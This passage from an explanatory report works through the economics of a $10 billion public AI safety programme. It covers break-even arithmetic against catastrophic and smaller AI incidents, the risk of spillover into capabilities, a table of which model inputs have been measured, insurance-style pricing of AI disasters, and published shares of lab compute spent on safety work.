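A $10 billion programme aimed at a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if it lowers the chance of that disaster by one percentage point. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $100 trillion, and the same programme breaks even if it lowers the chance by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

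Preventing smaller accidents is a harder way for the programme to justify its cost, but its effect would be easier to measure. Jackson expects harmful AI incidents to become a regular part of life and cites RAND work describing plausible incidents costing millions to billions of dollars. If a typical serious incident cost $2 billion, the programme would have to prevent five of them to justify its cost. Investigators could check this by counting incidents and comparing protected industries with unprotected ones, whereas no one could observe a 1-in-10,000 fall in the chance of a catastrophe.

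A break-even result shows how little a programme would need to achieve to justify its cost. This helps answer a critic who says that $10 billion is obviously too much, but it does not show that the programme would achieve even that little. If the loss in the denominator is large enough, almost any programme passes the test, including a badly designed one.

Because the potential loss is so large, a small increase in risk would also do great harm. If spillover from the programme raised the chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm would be $10 billion, as much as the programme cost. The calculation does not show whether a real programme would lower or raise the probability. It also does not compare alternatives. A rule that achieved the same protection for $1 billion could be a much better choice, even if the programme's benefits comfortably exceeded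 its cost.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

The models differ more in their starting numbers and assumptions than in their logic, and most of those inputs that matter for AI safety are judgements.

| Input | How the models treat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private research that public money attracts (m) | Absent from Gan's model, which contains no grants | Measured for defence and health research, not for AI safety |
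| Protective share of that research (f) | Developers choose it in Jensen and colleagues' model | No known estimate |
| Spillover into capabilities (s) | Zero in Gan's baseline | Indirect, from correlations between safety and capability scores |
| Effect of safety research on danger | Gan's lab halves the hazard every eight months | Judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe without more safety work | 25 to 75 per cent in Gan's main cases | Judgement |
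| Effect of compute on the speed of research | Gan uses a square root | Assumption |
| Division of a lab's compute | 50, 5 and 45 per cent in Gan's baseline | Partly measured, from company accounts |
| Value of preventing a death | Central to Jones's argument | Measured for ordinary risks, not for global catastrophe |

Better data would not resolve all the uncertainty. Economists have studied the return on ordinary public research for decades, yet the Federation of American Scientists reports that estimates still vary greatly with the method and data used.

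The cost of a disaster may be easier to narrow down than its probability. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would still be estimating, but they would have to describe a specific disaster and add up its costs, so break-even calculations could use a firmer figure for the loss.

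Funders could also roughly measure what share of private research is protective if labs kept suitable records. Anthropic has estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026. If labs published such figures regularly, a funder could see whether the share rose after a grant. But Anthropic's estimate relied on staff labelling the work as best they could, and the company says it normally plans its compute as a single pool instead of tracking each task.
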